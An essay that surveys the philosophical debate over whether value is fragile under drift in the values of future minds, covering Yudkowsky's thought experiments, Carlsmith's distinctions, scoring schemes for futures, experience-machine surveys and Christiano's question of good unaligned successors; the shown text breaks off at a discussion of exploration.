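# Is value fragile? How much of what matters would survive in descendants whose values have drifted

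## What the fragility claim says and how to measure a loss of value

Value fragility is the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly different values would be worth very little by the original values. Value robustness is the opposing claim that such a future would keep most of its worth. Descendants here include biological people, artificial minds, software copies of human brains, and anything else that comes to hold power over the future. Their values will probably differ from those of people alive now, and the dispute is about how much value would be lost as a result.

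The debate takes its name from *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He claimed that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" if it is "not shaped by a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance" from "human morals and metamorals". A goal system is the set of aims behind the choices that shape the future, and metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals. On his view, morals can change a great deal, provided that the standards guiding the change are also inherited from humans.

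Yudkowsky accepted more change than his critics sometimes notice. He wrote that if things go right, the future will be a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like humans, trade in goods nobody today could imagine and live lives nobody today could follow. A component of value is one thing that a mind cares about for its own sake, and he allowed that some components could be lost without making the future worthless. He claimed only that more than one is critical, meaning that its loss alone would make the future worthless. His examples were boredom (the wish not to do the same thing over and over), contact with reality, and conscious experience. He had some doubt about consciousness because he did not know whether a mind could have all the rest without it.

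He denied that the future would turn out to be worthwhile without anyone aiming for that. His usual contrast is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. Nothing in such a mind moves it toward friendship or discovery, and once it controls everything, no one else can steer it toward them. On his account, people who hope for a future that is wonderful in alien ways are relying on a value of their own, and such a future will come about only if someone holds that value and acts on it.

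This relies on the difference between terminal and instrumental value. To value something terminally is to care about it for its own sake, and to value it instrumentally is to care about it as a means to something else. A mind may explore because exploring helps it achieve other goals, and stop when it no longer helps. A person who hates monotony would still want something new. Yudkowsky thought that most possible minds would value novelty only instrumentally.

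Readers objected at once in the comments beneath the essay on LessWrong. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had read all the earlier posts and still rejected the conclusion, and asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values at all. Yudkowsky replied that people who call evolution's path fortunate are judging it by the values it gave them. To another commenter, he compared hoping for a good future without human values to hoping to win a lottery with a random ticket, because the space is big, the target is small and the aim is poor. That argument is strong against a blind draw from all possible goals, but it gives much less guidance about near misses, such as descendants whose values have drifted. A third commenter complained that the thesis was not properly defined until somebody specified the set of alternative goals, and that complaint still holds.

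In MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that getting a goal system 90% right does not secure 90% of the value, just as dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly does not reach someone who is 90% similar to him. He distinguished this from the related thesis that human values are complex, meaning that even the shortest exact description of them would be long. Something can be complex without being fragile, like a photograph that survives a few wrong pixels, or fragile without being complex, like a phone number that one wrong digit ruins. The analogy therefore illustrates fragility but gives no reason to think that values are more like phone numbers than photographs.

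### Four claims under one name

Joe Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) separates several claims that people often make together. Four of them matter here, and someone could accept any one while doubting the others.

An agent's values on reflection are those it would endorse after idealized thought about its own values. According to Carlsmith's version of value fragility, if two agents' values on reflection differ slightly, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be worth little by the other's. The claim applies to humans and machines alike. If it holds, an AI with slightly wrong values should be as pessimistic about a human-run future as humans are about a future run by that AI, and two humans might have reason to be pessimistic about futures run by each other.

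The usual theoretical support for the fragility claim is extremal Goodhart. An agent pursues a proxy, a goal that resembles the true goal, and the proxy tracks the true goal in ordinary cases but not at the proxy's extreme values. An outcome with the highest possible proxy score may then be no better, by the true goal, than one picked at random. In an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith granted that this falls short of a proof, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks.

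Fragility is at best a default, and some pairs of goals are exceptions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be fully satisfied with a paperclip maximizer's universe, though the maximizer would count a universe with one paperclip as a near-total loss. An agent that gives some weight to its neighbour's values may leave the neighbour well off. People whose ethics centre on preventing suffering can be comparatively untroubled by a universe of paperclips or rocks.

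Even if small differences in final values would be ruinous, small psychological differences might be harmless, because a wide range of starting points might lead to the same values after enough thought. Carlsmith's best guess is that small variations on a single person would often converge. He added, as an intuition, that when he hazily pictures the ideal futures of various other people, he would not be surprised to find them pretty great by his own standards. Yudkowsky left open a similar possibility in 2013. If an AI worked out what people would want after reflection, instead of following a list its programmers wrote, a project with 20% kinder researchers might do no better than its rival, because small differences in good intentions would mostly not affect the result.

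There is also an empirical claim that real agents with mature technology will engage in extreme optimization, searching so widely and forcefully for the top-scoring outcome that ordinary correlations between goals may no longer hold. A powerful agent would not obviously behave this way. It might get 99% of what it wants from a modest stock of resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%. It might care about keeping rules as well as about outcomes. Carlsmith also worried that the paperclip example unfairly favors the fragility claim, because paperclips are so far from human values that even mild pursuit of them yields nothing people care about. If an AI instead tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a slightly skewed idea of each, moderate pursuit of its goals might lead to much the same conduct as moderate pursuit of the intended ones. It seems that optimization would have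 to be somewhat extreme before the results diverged, but nobody has worked out how extreme.

The last claim extends fragility to a future in which many agents share power and none has exactly the original values. One argument for it is that capable agents would bargain until they behaved like a single agent with blended goals. Another is that they would divide the universe among themselves and fill their portions with different things, such as paperclips, staples and thumbtacks. Someone who values none of these would gain nothing from the variety. Carlsmith noted that many people still find shared power reassuring, and said he had no compelling account of why it should be.

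Two replies to his essay tried to supply one. Matthew Barnett pointed out that a thoroughly selfish person today faces a world billions of times more powerful, with quite different values, and usually keeps some property and autonomy thanks to law and custom. This is true of ordinary life, but such a person still holds a small share of power, and Carlsmith had set that case aside. Owen Cotton-Barratt's reply fits the question better. He suggested that when many agents must deal with each other, each has reason to reward considerate behaviour in the others, and that much of what people value is of this kind. A group is also less likely than a single mind to overlook something important. He concluded that value may be only moderately fragile, so that several attempts at it are much safer than one.

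### Sensitive to what change, through what process

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, raised a more basic doubt in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. In the standard examples of fragility, she observed, someone writes down human values and leaves out a whole item, such as consciousness, which is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A description can be imperfect without leaving out a whole item, and she saw no demonstration that any error at all loses everything of value. A somewhat misaligned future might seem to people today like a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one available.

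The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner thought the debate Grace set off kept repeating itself because the participants had not fully specified their question. He argued that fragility measures how sensitive the worth of the outcome is to a change in the starting point, so it has no definite size until one states what changes and what process turns values into outcomes. The change could be to the training of a learning system or to the finished goal of a maximizer. The process also affects the result. A maximizer takes the single top-scoring option, while a quantilizer, a milder design, picks at random from among the better ones, so the same flawed goal may be disastrous in a maximizer and tolerable in a quantilizer.

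Suppose Ana and Ben are asked whether value is fragile. Both believe that an all-powerful maximizer whose goal left out novelty would repeat one experience for as long as it could. Both believe that the same mind would do little harm in a society able to outvote and correct it. They also agree on how likely each situation is. Ana takes the question to be about the maximizer and answers yes, while Ben takes it to be about the society and answers no. Their answers differ only because they interpret the question differently.

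John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed that the question was incomplete, but he thought it needed a measure of distance between values rather than a full story about how AI arrives and who controls it. If every answer depends on such a story, nobody can study fragility once and apply the answer to other stories. The choice of measure matters because two goals that seem nearly identical to a person may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, and goals that seem very different may be close together. He therefore preferred to ask under which measures of distance nearby values lead to outcomes of nearly equal worth.

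He put this in terms of a utility function, a rule *u* that gives each possible state of the world a score. A second rule, *u′*, is a slightly altered version of *u*. The test takes the state that scores highest on *u′* among those a given scenario allows, and checks its score on *u*. If that score is close to the best possible on *u*, value was robust to the alteration. The process now appears only as a limit on which states are reachable. Turner agreed that this was essentially what he had in mind.

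Wentworth also sketched a toy model. Near the best state, one can approximate the loss of worth by a sum of squared displacements, each with its own weight:

loss ≈ ½(*k*₁*d*₁² + *k*₂*d*₂²)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are distances moved in two directions, and the weights *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how much each direction matters under the original values. Let the best state have a value of 1, with *k*₁ = 100 and *k*₂ = 0.02. A shift of 0.1 in the first direction then lowers the value by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, or half the total. The same shift in the second direction lowers it by 0.0001. So slightly different values can lead to a large loss or almost none, depending on the direction, and a list of which components changed may be more useful than any single figure for how much values changed overall. Wentworth warned that the model has a very long list of problems. One is clear from the formula, which holds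 only near the peak, while the fear about extreme optimization is that a small change in the goal moves the outcome far from the peak.

### Putting a number on the loss

Comparing "almost nothing of worth" with "most of what matters" requires a common scale. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 paper by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for the research group Forethought, defines one that suits a wide range of moral views. Near-term human extinction with no morally valuable successor scores 0, and the best feasible future scores 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which excludes perfection and anything else with less than one chance in ten thousand.

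The score of any other future that is better than extinction is the probability *p* at which having that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that brings the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. If a sure future is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction, it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. A future worse than extinction gets a negative score by a similar comparison. If certain extinction is exactly as good as a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of some dreadful one, the dreadful one scores −0.25, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 0.

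The comparison is about which prospect is better, which may differ from the one a cautious person would choose. It also assumes a moral view that can rank any two prospects consistently enough for averages of this sort to make sense. (The formal conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory.) Views on which some outcomes are incomparable can't be scored. Many views that put duties or rights ahead of consequences still can be, since a person can rank outcomes without being committed to always bringing about the best one.

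Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it is worth more than half as much as the best feasible one. They sort moral views by how many of the likely futures are mostly great, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. A view is fussy if few of these futures are mostly great (roughly, under 1%) and easygoing if many are.

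The fragility claim is harder to accept when it is stated as a gamble. Consider a future with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live almost as they like, with war gone and nature restored. Anyone who scores this future below one half must hold that a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction is better than having it for sure. Many readers will balk at that, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the low score is not intuitively obvious. They still accept it, because they conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, and the expected value of the future if it does survive below 10% of the best feasible.

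But a low score can mislead. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautioned against picturing a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best as barren or neutral. The present world with all its pain removed might score no higher. Yudkowsky's dull universe, whose loss nobody would mourn, belongs at 0. Both scores round to 0.00, even though a person choosing between the two futures would find them very different. The score also depends on the benchmark. If civilization could settle far more galaxies than anyone had thought, then on views where more flourishing is always better, the score of a happy civilization around one star would drop toward 0, even though nobody's life there had changed.

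The loss from value drift is measured by the ratio of the drifted future's value to the value the future would have had without drift, both judged by the original values. Suppose a future with unchanged values would be worth 0.08 and a drifted one 0.06. Both fall far short of mostly great, but drift has destroyed only a quarter of the value the future would otherwise have had. If the future with unchanged values would instead be worth 0.8, drift to 0.06 would destroy more than nine-tenths. A low score for the drifted future is therefore weak evidence of fragility unless we also estimate what would have happened without the drift.

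### Why values would change at all

Value drift is change over time in what a lineage of minds cares about, whatever the cause. Culture is a familiar cause, as when societies that once took slavery for granted came to condemn it. Training is a newer one. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson paraphrased an argument by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind reveals little about what it will want in new conditions, much as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream and contraception. Minds may also change their own values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people engineering their own preferences, and their children's, until they are delighted with mediocre circumstances, and Yudkowsky warned in 2013 of AIs that improve themselves in ways that fail to preserve their goals. Competition could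 also change values without anyone intending it. An em is a working software emulation of a particular human brain, which its operators can copy and run at different speeds. If some ems earn more than others, the higher earners will be copied more and their values will spread.

Everyone's values drift a little over a lifetime. Carlsmith pointed out that a book, a documentary or a love affair can change a person's values slightly, so anyone who took the fragility claim to its extreme would have to distrust even their own later self. He stressed that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this extreme view, and hardly anyone regards growing older as a catastrophe. But small changes can add up over many generations, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* counts the permanent erosion of everything valuable by evolutionary processes as an existential catastrophe, even if no one goes extinct. The same work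 raises the possibility that values and institutions will lock in during this century, which would stop the drift and leave whichever values were dominant at the time in place.

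## Thought experiments about minds that lack one human value

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence that a small change in values could ruin the future is a set of three imagined minds. Each controls everything and has nearly all human values, but lacks one. He expected readers to find almost nothing worth having in the future such a mind would make. He also anticipated the objection that a superintelligence would surely notice its mistake. On his account it has made no mistake, because it judges its actions by the values it has, and it lacks the only value that would give it a reason to act differently.

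Readers can agree that these futures sound awful and still disagree about how much value they contain. Concluding that they are worth almost nothing requires a general principle about value, and for each of the three minds, some thoughtful people reject the principle.

### One perfect experience, forever

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky first imagines a mind with no sense of boredom. It finds the single experience that scores highest and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Even if the experience is superb, a trillion identical copies seem to add very little to the first one. Whether other minds would develop something like boredom anyway is a separate, empirical question.

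That judgement depends on the principle that exact repeats of a good experience are worth little or nothing. One way to defend the principle is to deny that the repeats are additional experiences. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered two brains that are identical down to the last atom and in the same conscious state. He calls the view that two experiences are taking place Duplication, and the view that there is only one, with two physical bases, Unification. If Unification is right, the mind without boredom has produced only one excellent experience in all of history, and Yudkowsky's verdict follows.

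Unification has few defenders. The only explicit opinion Bostrom could find in print was in Arnold Zuboff's *One Self* (1990), which supports it. Zuboff asks the reader to imagine lying unconscious next to an exact duplicate while the two bodies swap parts, one at a time, until every part has changed places. The reader does not seem to move to the other side at any single step, yet by the end the two seem to have switched. Zuboff concludes that the same person had both bodies throughout and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom disagreed. Someone who accepts Duplication can say that there were two streams of experience throughout, one on each side, and that it does not matter which brain we call which.

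Bostrom's main argument against Unification is that, if it were true, copying a brain in agony would add no agony, and torturing someone would do no harm if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, and in an infinite universe every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever anyone does. Nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure. People would also lose their usual reason to trust observation. If the universe is big enough, a few observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. We rely on the reading of 2.7 because far more observers get it, but under Unification the experience of reading 3.1 would be just as frequent.

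The infinite universe also makes Unification useless to Yudkowsky. If nothing anyone does can add an experience to the universe, a galaxy full of varied and joyful lives adds no more than the endless replay does.

A defender of his verdict does better to grant that the copies are real experiences and say that variety matters too. But hardly anyone would say that a trillion identical hours of agony are about as bad as one, so the defender must also hold that repetition makes good experiences less valuable without making bad ones less bad. This asymmetry is coherent. Perhaps much of what makes a life good lies in learning, projects and surprises that no single hour can contain, whereas agony is bad even without context. But the asymmetry is an extra assumption, and people who think that pleasure and pain count in the same way will reject it.

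The trillionth replay feels exactly as fresh to this mind as the first, so it would never want to leave. Some of a reader's dismay may come from imagining how bored they would be in its place.

### The feeling of discovery without the discovery

Yudkowsky next imagines a mind that wants the feelings humans most enjoy but does not care whether they match anything outside it. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. He calls the resulting future boring and repetitive because its novelty is only apparent. Part of the distaste is then for repetition, as in the case of endless replay, so a cleaner version would give the mind experiences that really do vary but are all false.

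He says that this mind has become its own experience machine. The phrase comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a device that could give its users any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick asked whether readers would plug in for life. In his 1989 version, everyone has a machine, so nobody has to stay behind to help others, and users forget that they ever plugged in. Nozick presumed that most people would still refuse. He was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it.

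According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. Most people refuse the machine, apparently because contact with reality matters to them for its own sake, and the best explanation for why it matters to so many people is that it really is valuable. Hedonists and others who think that only mental states can be good for a person reject that conclusion. For decades, their critics treated the thought experiment as a decisive refutation of their view.

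Experiments have since made the refusal harder to interpret. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers put Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the scenario in 2010, asking undergraduates to suppose that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives, but only 13% did when real life meant a maximum-security prison. When it meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, the group split evenly.

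If contact with reality were what people mainly cared about, nearly everyone in the Monaco group should have left. De Brigard attributed the result to status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever one already has. He still holds this view, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds that people already find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

His study was small, with 24 students per condition (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*), so the 13% who chose prison were three people. Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that leaving the machine means losing everyone you have ever known, which might by itself explain why people stay. Reversing the scenario also doesn't remove status quo bias, which now favors the machine because it is the familiar option.

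Weijers designed a scenario that favours neither side. A stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one or the other for good. He will forget the choice and believe he is in reality either way. Asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else, about 55% of students chose the machine.

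In his 2018 slides, Weijers broke the shift in responses away from Nozick's version into steps. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 percentage points, asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves for another 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality for 12 more. In the earlier paper, he had concluded that his relatively unbiased version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

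Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected to this reasoning because Boris is much happier in the machine. Someone could care about reality for its own sake and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit that reading, since far more people gave up the machine for Monaco than for prison. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be just as happy and live just as long whichever he chose. Of 81 online participants, 73 said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

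The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had a reasonable defence. Participants explained their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. Indifferent participants should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. A more serious limit is that participants gave up no happiness by choosing reality, so even the faintest preference for reality, or the faintest doubt about hedonism, was enough to decide their answer.

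Weijers's later surveys suggest that some of what looks like attachment to reality is attachment to people. He asked 140 American adults whether they would accept a permanent place in a private machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable lives, and 58% declined. He offered a separate group of 101 the same choice, but in their scenario all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. Participants would have no real contact with their family and friends whatever they chose, but inside the machine they would seem to meet improved versions of them. Only 32% of this group declined.

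The value of contact with reality supports value fragility only if a future without such contact would be worth almost nothing. Rowland's result shows only that most people give it some weight. Half of De Brigard's Monaco group preferred an illusory life to a real and very comfortable one. They may have been biased toward the familiar, but their choice would be strange if they thought a life without contact with reality was nearly worthless. Weijers's online participants were least resistant to entering a machine in the survey where everyone they loved had already gone into one, which is also the survey closest to Yudkowsky's case.

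All these questions, however, were about what is best for one person, while Yudkowsky's verdict is about a whole universe. Someone might think a machine life would be quite good for Boris and still regard a universe containing nothing else as a terrible waste.

### Achievement with nobody there

Yudkowsky's last example is a mind that has every human value except an interest in subjective experience. It builds an unconscious system that makes genuine discoveries forever, with no one to enjoy them. Yudkowsky doubted whether such a system is possible, but he thought a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

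The principle here is that nothing has much value unless someone experiences it. This is probably the most widely shared of the three principles, but some people reject it. Carlsmith mentions acquaintances who lean toward illusionism, roughly the view that consciousness, understood as an inner feel beyond what the brain does, is an illusion. They are much less excited than Yudkowsky about deep ties between consciousness and moral importance, though Carlsmith calls this a fringe position. Someone who thinks knowledge or great achievements are good in themselves could also disagree. To them, a universe full of proofs, cathedrals and explored planets but without consciousness would lack something important, yet still be better than bare rock.

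It also matters whether a mind could have all of human psychology except consciousness. Bostrom assumes, for the sake of his arguments, that a computer running a suitable program would have experiences. If so, such a mind is impossible, because a machine that copied everything a person does in savouring a discovery would savour it too. An alien optimizer might still make discoveries by quite different means and feel nothing.

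### Wholes worth less than their parts

The deluded mind has wonderful experiences but no real achievements, while the unconscious mind has real achievements but no experiences. Each one's future is supposed to be worth almost nothing, yet a future with both wonderful experiences and real achievements would be magnificent. This would be impossible if the value of a future were the sum of the values of its parts.

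Philosophers call value additive when the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. As *The Significance of Value Additivity* recounts, G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming that value is always additive, and he called the exceptions organic unities. For example, delicious ingredients can make a disgusting dish, and a football team of brilliant individualists can lose to mediocre players who work well together. One of Moore's own examples resembles Yudkowsky's worry about consciousness. He thought that a beautiful object nobody is aware of has very little value, while awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal, more than the sum of the separate values of the awareness and the object.

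In the endless replay, too, each repetition is a splendid experience considered alone. Defenders of Yudkowsky's verdict say the whole is poor because of how the repetitions relate to one another. All three thought experiments therefore depend on organic unities, and someone who judges value strictly by adding up pleasures will not be persuaded by at least the first two.

Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the assumption that the factors that make acts right or wrong combine by addition. Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan called these contrast arguments. If the cases seem to differ morally, people conclude that the factor matters, and they tend to expect it to make the same difference everywhere. Kagan objected that this expectation is safe only if the additive assumption is true. If two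 factors are multiplied instead, changing one makes a large difference when the other is high and no difference when the other is zero.

Yudkowsky's cases are also contrast arguments, since each compares a human future with the same future minus one value. Kagan's point helps Yudkowsky against anyone who assumes that losing one value out of many must remove only a small share of the future's total worth. It also limits what Yudkowsky can infer from his examples. The harm done by losing novelty completely while everything else stays the same may be a poor guide to the harm done by losing some of it, or by losing it in lives that differ from ours in many other ways.

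### Deleting a value and blurring it

All three minds lack one human value entirely, much as Grace's description of a face leaves out the nostrils. A machine that has learned from many faces tends instead to produce a picture that is slightly wrong in many places but usually still looks much like a face. Grace guessed that imperfectly learned values would be more like this picture than like the description with a missing feature, a guess that experiments could test. The same seems plausible for ordinary value drift, since a grandchild usually cares somewhat more or less than a grandparent did about privacy, piety or adventure, and rarely lacks a whole category of human concern.

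The three thought experiments look very different if the values are blurred rather than removed. Descendants with a weaker sense of boredom might happily spend forty years on one hobby. Descendants who cared less about contact with reality might spend most of their time in virtual worlds, perhaps with real friends. Both groups would seem eccentric to us, but few people would call their lives worthless. A blurred interest in consciousness is harder to picture, since experience can seem to be either present or absent, but Bostrom argues that even the number of experiences can be fractional. He imagines slowly splitting a computer that is running a conscious mind into two by inserting imperfect insulation through all its parts, and concludes that some intermediate cases contain more than one copy of the experience but fewer than two.

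Blurring is not automatically safe, though. Suppose that a future's worth depends on ten components, each at a level between 0 and 1, and that all ten would be at 1 without drift. If worth is their average, deleting one component leaves 0.9 of it. If worth is their product, deleting one leaves nothing, as in Yudkowsky's cases. Now suppose drift instead lowers all ten components to 0.9. The average is again 0.9, but the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With three components it would be about 0.73, and with thirty about 0.04. So even someone convinced that losing any one component is fatal can't draw conclusions about drift in general without knowing how many components there are and how far each has slipped, neither of which can be learned from intuitions about deletion.

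Yudkowsky also applied his claim to changes other than deletions. Carlsmith cites a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that as someone begins to mutate it, the value created by the corresponding AI falls off rapidly. This would make value fragile to small errors of any kind, which Grace doubted and none of Yudkowsky's three minds illustrates. A reader offered Grace a closer example. He had once tried to spell out what it would mean for an AI to fulfil human requests, and found that "fulfil", "human" and "request" each needed a long, delicate definition that was easy to get wrong. His experience shows how hard it is to write values down, but it is weaker evidence about values that pass from one mind to another without anyone writing them down, as most human values do.

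A better defence of Yudkowsky is that a slightly distorted value may lead to the same outcome as a missing one. A mind that cares slightly too little about novelty, and must trade it against some other good at a fixed rate, might find that the best plan by its own standards contains no novelty. Whether that happens depends on how the mind combines its goals and how hard it pursues them. The thought experiments don't cover this step because they start with the value already gone.

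### People who would choose these futures

Carlsmith raises a different objection, that a decent number of humans, including friends of his, endorse a future that repeats the best experience over and over, or one in which people have the best possible experiences inside machines. He admits that his social circle is unusual. But if his friends would still hold these views after careful reflection, then on Yudkowsky's account he and they are in effect paperclip maximizers relative to each other.

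Carlsmith allows that people who disagree about a universe of repeated bliss might change their minds after more thought, but he regards the assumption that everyone would converge as convenient and so far undefended. Hardly any thoughtful people want a universe of paperclips, whereas supporters of the universe of repeated bliss understand what critics dislike about it and still judge it excellent. Such futures seem to lie within the range of human moral opinion, some distance from the alien emptiness that Yudkowsky uses them to illustrate.

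The paperclip example may have influenced people's judgements about these thought experiments. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 essay, attributes the common expectation of worthless AI futures partly to a stereotype of AIs as paperclip maximizers or alien creatures with random preferences. Its main evidence, a Twitter poll, is weak. But Yudkowsky makes the same substitution in *Value is Fragile*, where he moves from minds that lack a single human value to a universe tiled with paperclips, whose maker lacks all of them.

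### Successors we might be glad of

In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, meaning one that does not try to do what its operators want, would be morally valuable. He asked whether people should ever be glad to hand the universe to such an AI and let it pursue its own goals.

He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has no value, the gamble is worth 90% as much as a future under an aligned AI. A future under a good successor must be worth more than that, so less than a tenth of the value would be lost.

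Yudkowsky could agree with Christiano's unsentimental view of AIs in general. Christiano thought comparing AIs to corporations was just as accurate as comparing them to children, as many people do when they feel we should be happy for our artificial descendants whatever they choose. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some strange analogue of profit. He also thought a conscious AI may deserve good treatment even if its plans for the galaxies are worthless, a distinction people tend to miss out of compassion. If an AI happened to want things that turned out to have valuable experiences, he doubted that the amount of value would be significant, because nobody would be aiming for it.

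Christiano's case for good successors begins with a plan he called implausible and "completely insane". People would simulate a planet, rerunning evolution until it produced a civilization slightly less mature than our own. They would then test whether its members were kind, and especially whether they would hand power to a decent alien civilization rather than take a serious risk of extinction. If so, people would show them the real world and give them control of it. If every civilization did the same, the kind ones would in effect swap universes. Christiano thought this would be much better for everyone than each running a 10% risk of extinction.

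The plan is relevant to fragility even if it is impractical. These successors would have evolved separately, without anyone copying human values into them. Christiano asked whether their lives would matter less if the planets in the simulation were 10% smaller than real ones, or if someone had nudged the early random events to favour life. He tentatively answered that goodness probably does not depend on very detailed facts about a civilization. He remained very unsure about the broader question. If forced to guess, he would say that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, though more thought might move his estimate to 0% or above 90%.

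Commenters replied that his argument relied on human values without acknowledging it. If we like the simulated civilization because its members are kind, curious and capable of love, then it already shares the values that matter most to us. One commenter concluded that a supposedly unaligned AI is morally valuable exactly when it is in fact aligned, whether or not anyone designed it to be. Another argued that rerunning evolution is just a roundabout way to copy human values approximately.

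The reply is right that anyone who judges a successor to be good is using their own values to do so, as Yudkowsky had already pointed out. But this is weaker than his original claim, which required detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals. The simulated aliens inherit nothing from humans, so if they would make good successors, an approximate resemblance is enough. The two sides still disagree about how close the resemblance has to be, but they rely on intuitions about different cases, and both may be right about their own. Yudkowsky's minds match us in everything except one vital respect, while Christiano's aliens differ from us in countless respects, perhaps none of them vital.

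Christiano still thought people should strongly prefer to build aligned AI, even if they knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. With an aligned AI they can keep thinking about what they want, and handing control to an unaligned one is irreversible.

### What reactions to distant cases can establish

Intuitions deserve more weight here than in most disputes, because the fragility claim is about how good a future is by the original values. If nearly everyone who understood the endless replay judged it worthless, even after long reflection, it would be worthless by their values. But first reactions may not survive reflection, or may be reactions to something other than the replay. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, warns that psychological biases can seriously skew people's judgements about a scenario without their noticing.

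Reactions to the experience machine show how unreliable first answers to thought experiments can be. In Weijers's test of Nozick's original scenario, about a third of the people who refused gave reasons the scenario rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Training in philosophy does not seem to help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2018 study by Guido Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality had failed to imagine the case as described, compared with 39% of other people. In another 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. Some of that change may be reasonable, since a pill that makes you happy leaves your view of the world intact. Still, first reactions to a mind that fills galaxies for billions of years deserve at least as much caution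 as answers about one person in a tank.

The cases support the limited claim that, for many people, there is probably some component of value whose total absence would ruin the future. Consciousness is the most convincing candidate, and Yudkowsky needed only a few such components to make his original point. The cases give much less support to the idea that descendants with slightly different values would waste nearly everything, because they don't show which changes are likely or how much a partial loss would matter.

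Better questions could narrow the second of these gaps. The experiments on contact with reality asked people to choose between two lives. This shows which life they prefer, but not by how much. A survey could instead describe a universe of happy, deluded minds and ask what chance of the best feasible future, with extinction as the alternative, would be equally good. Someone who answered 1% would be close to Yudkowsky's view, while someone who answered 50% would be saying that a future with no contact with reality could still be half as good as the best feasible one.

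## Whether other minds would seek novelty anyway

Yudkowsky imagines a mind without boredom, but such minds might be rare in practice. He thinks human boredom is an accident of evolution. Exploring helped our ancestors survive, so they evolved a dislike of monotony, and people still feel it even when exploring gains them nothing. Aliens might or might not have evolved something similar.

Several commenters on LessWrong disagreed. They said that getting stuck in a rut is a common way to fail at almost any goal, so a capable agent will notice when it has exhausted the local opportunities and move on. If they are right, other minds will develop boredom without anyone building it in, and Yudkowsky chose a poor example of a value that could be lost.

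Both sides accept that capable minds explore. They disagree about how much a mind would keep exploring once it knew its environment well, and whether that exploration would include what people like about novelty.

### How little exploring is enough

Exploring means trying an option to learn about it, and exploiting means using whichever option currently looks best. Statisticians study the trade-off with a problem called the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Suppose one machine pays a dollar with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, but the gambler doesn't know this. A gambler who settles early on the machine that seems better may play the worse one for life. One who keeps alternating would earn about $50,000 less over a million pulls than one who always played the better machine.

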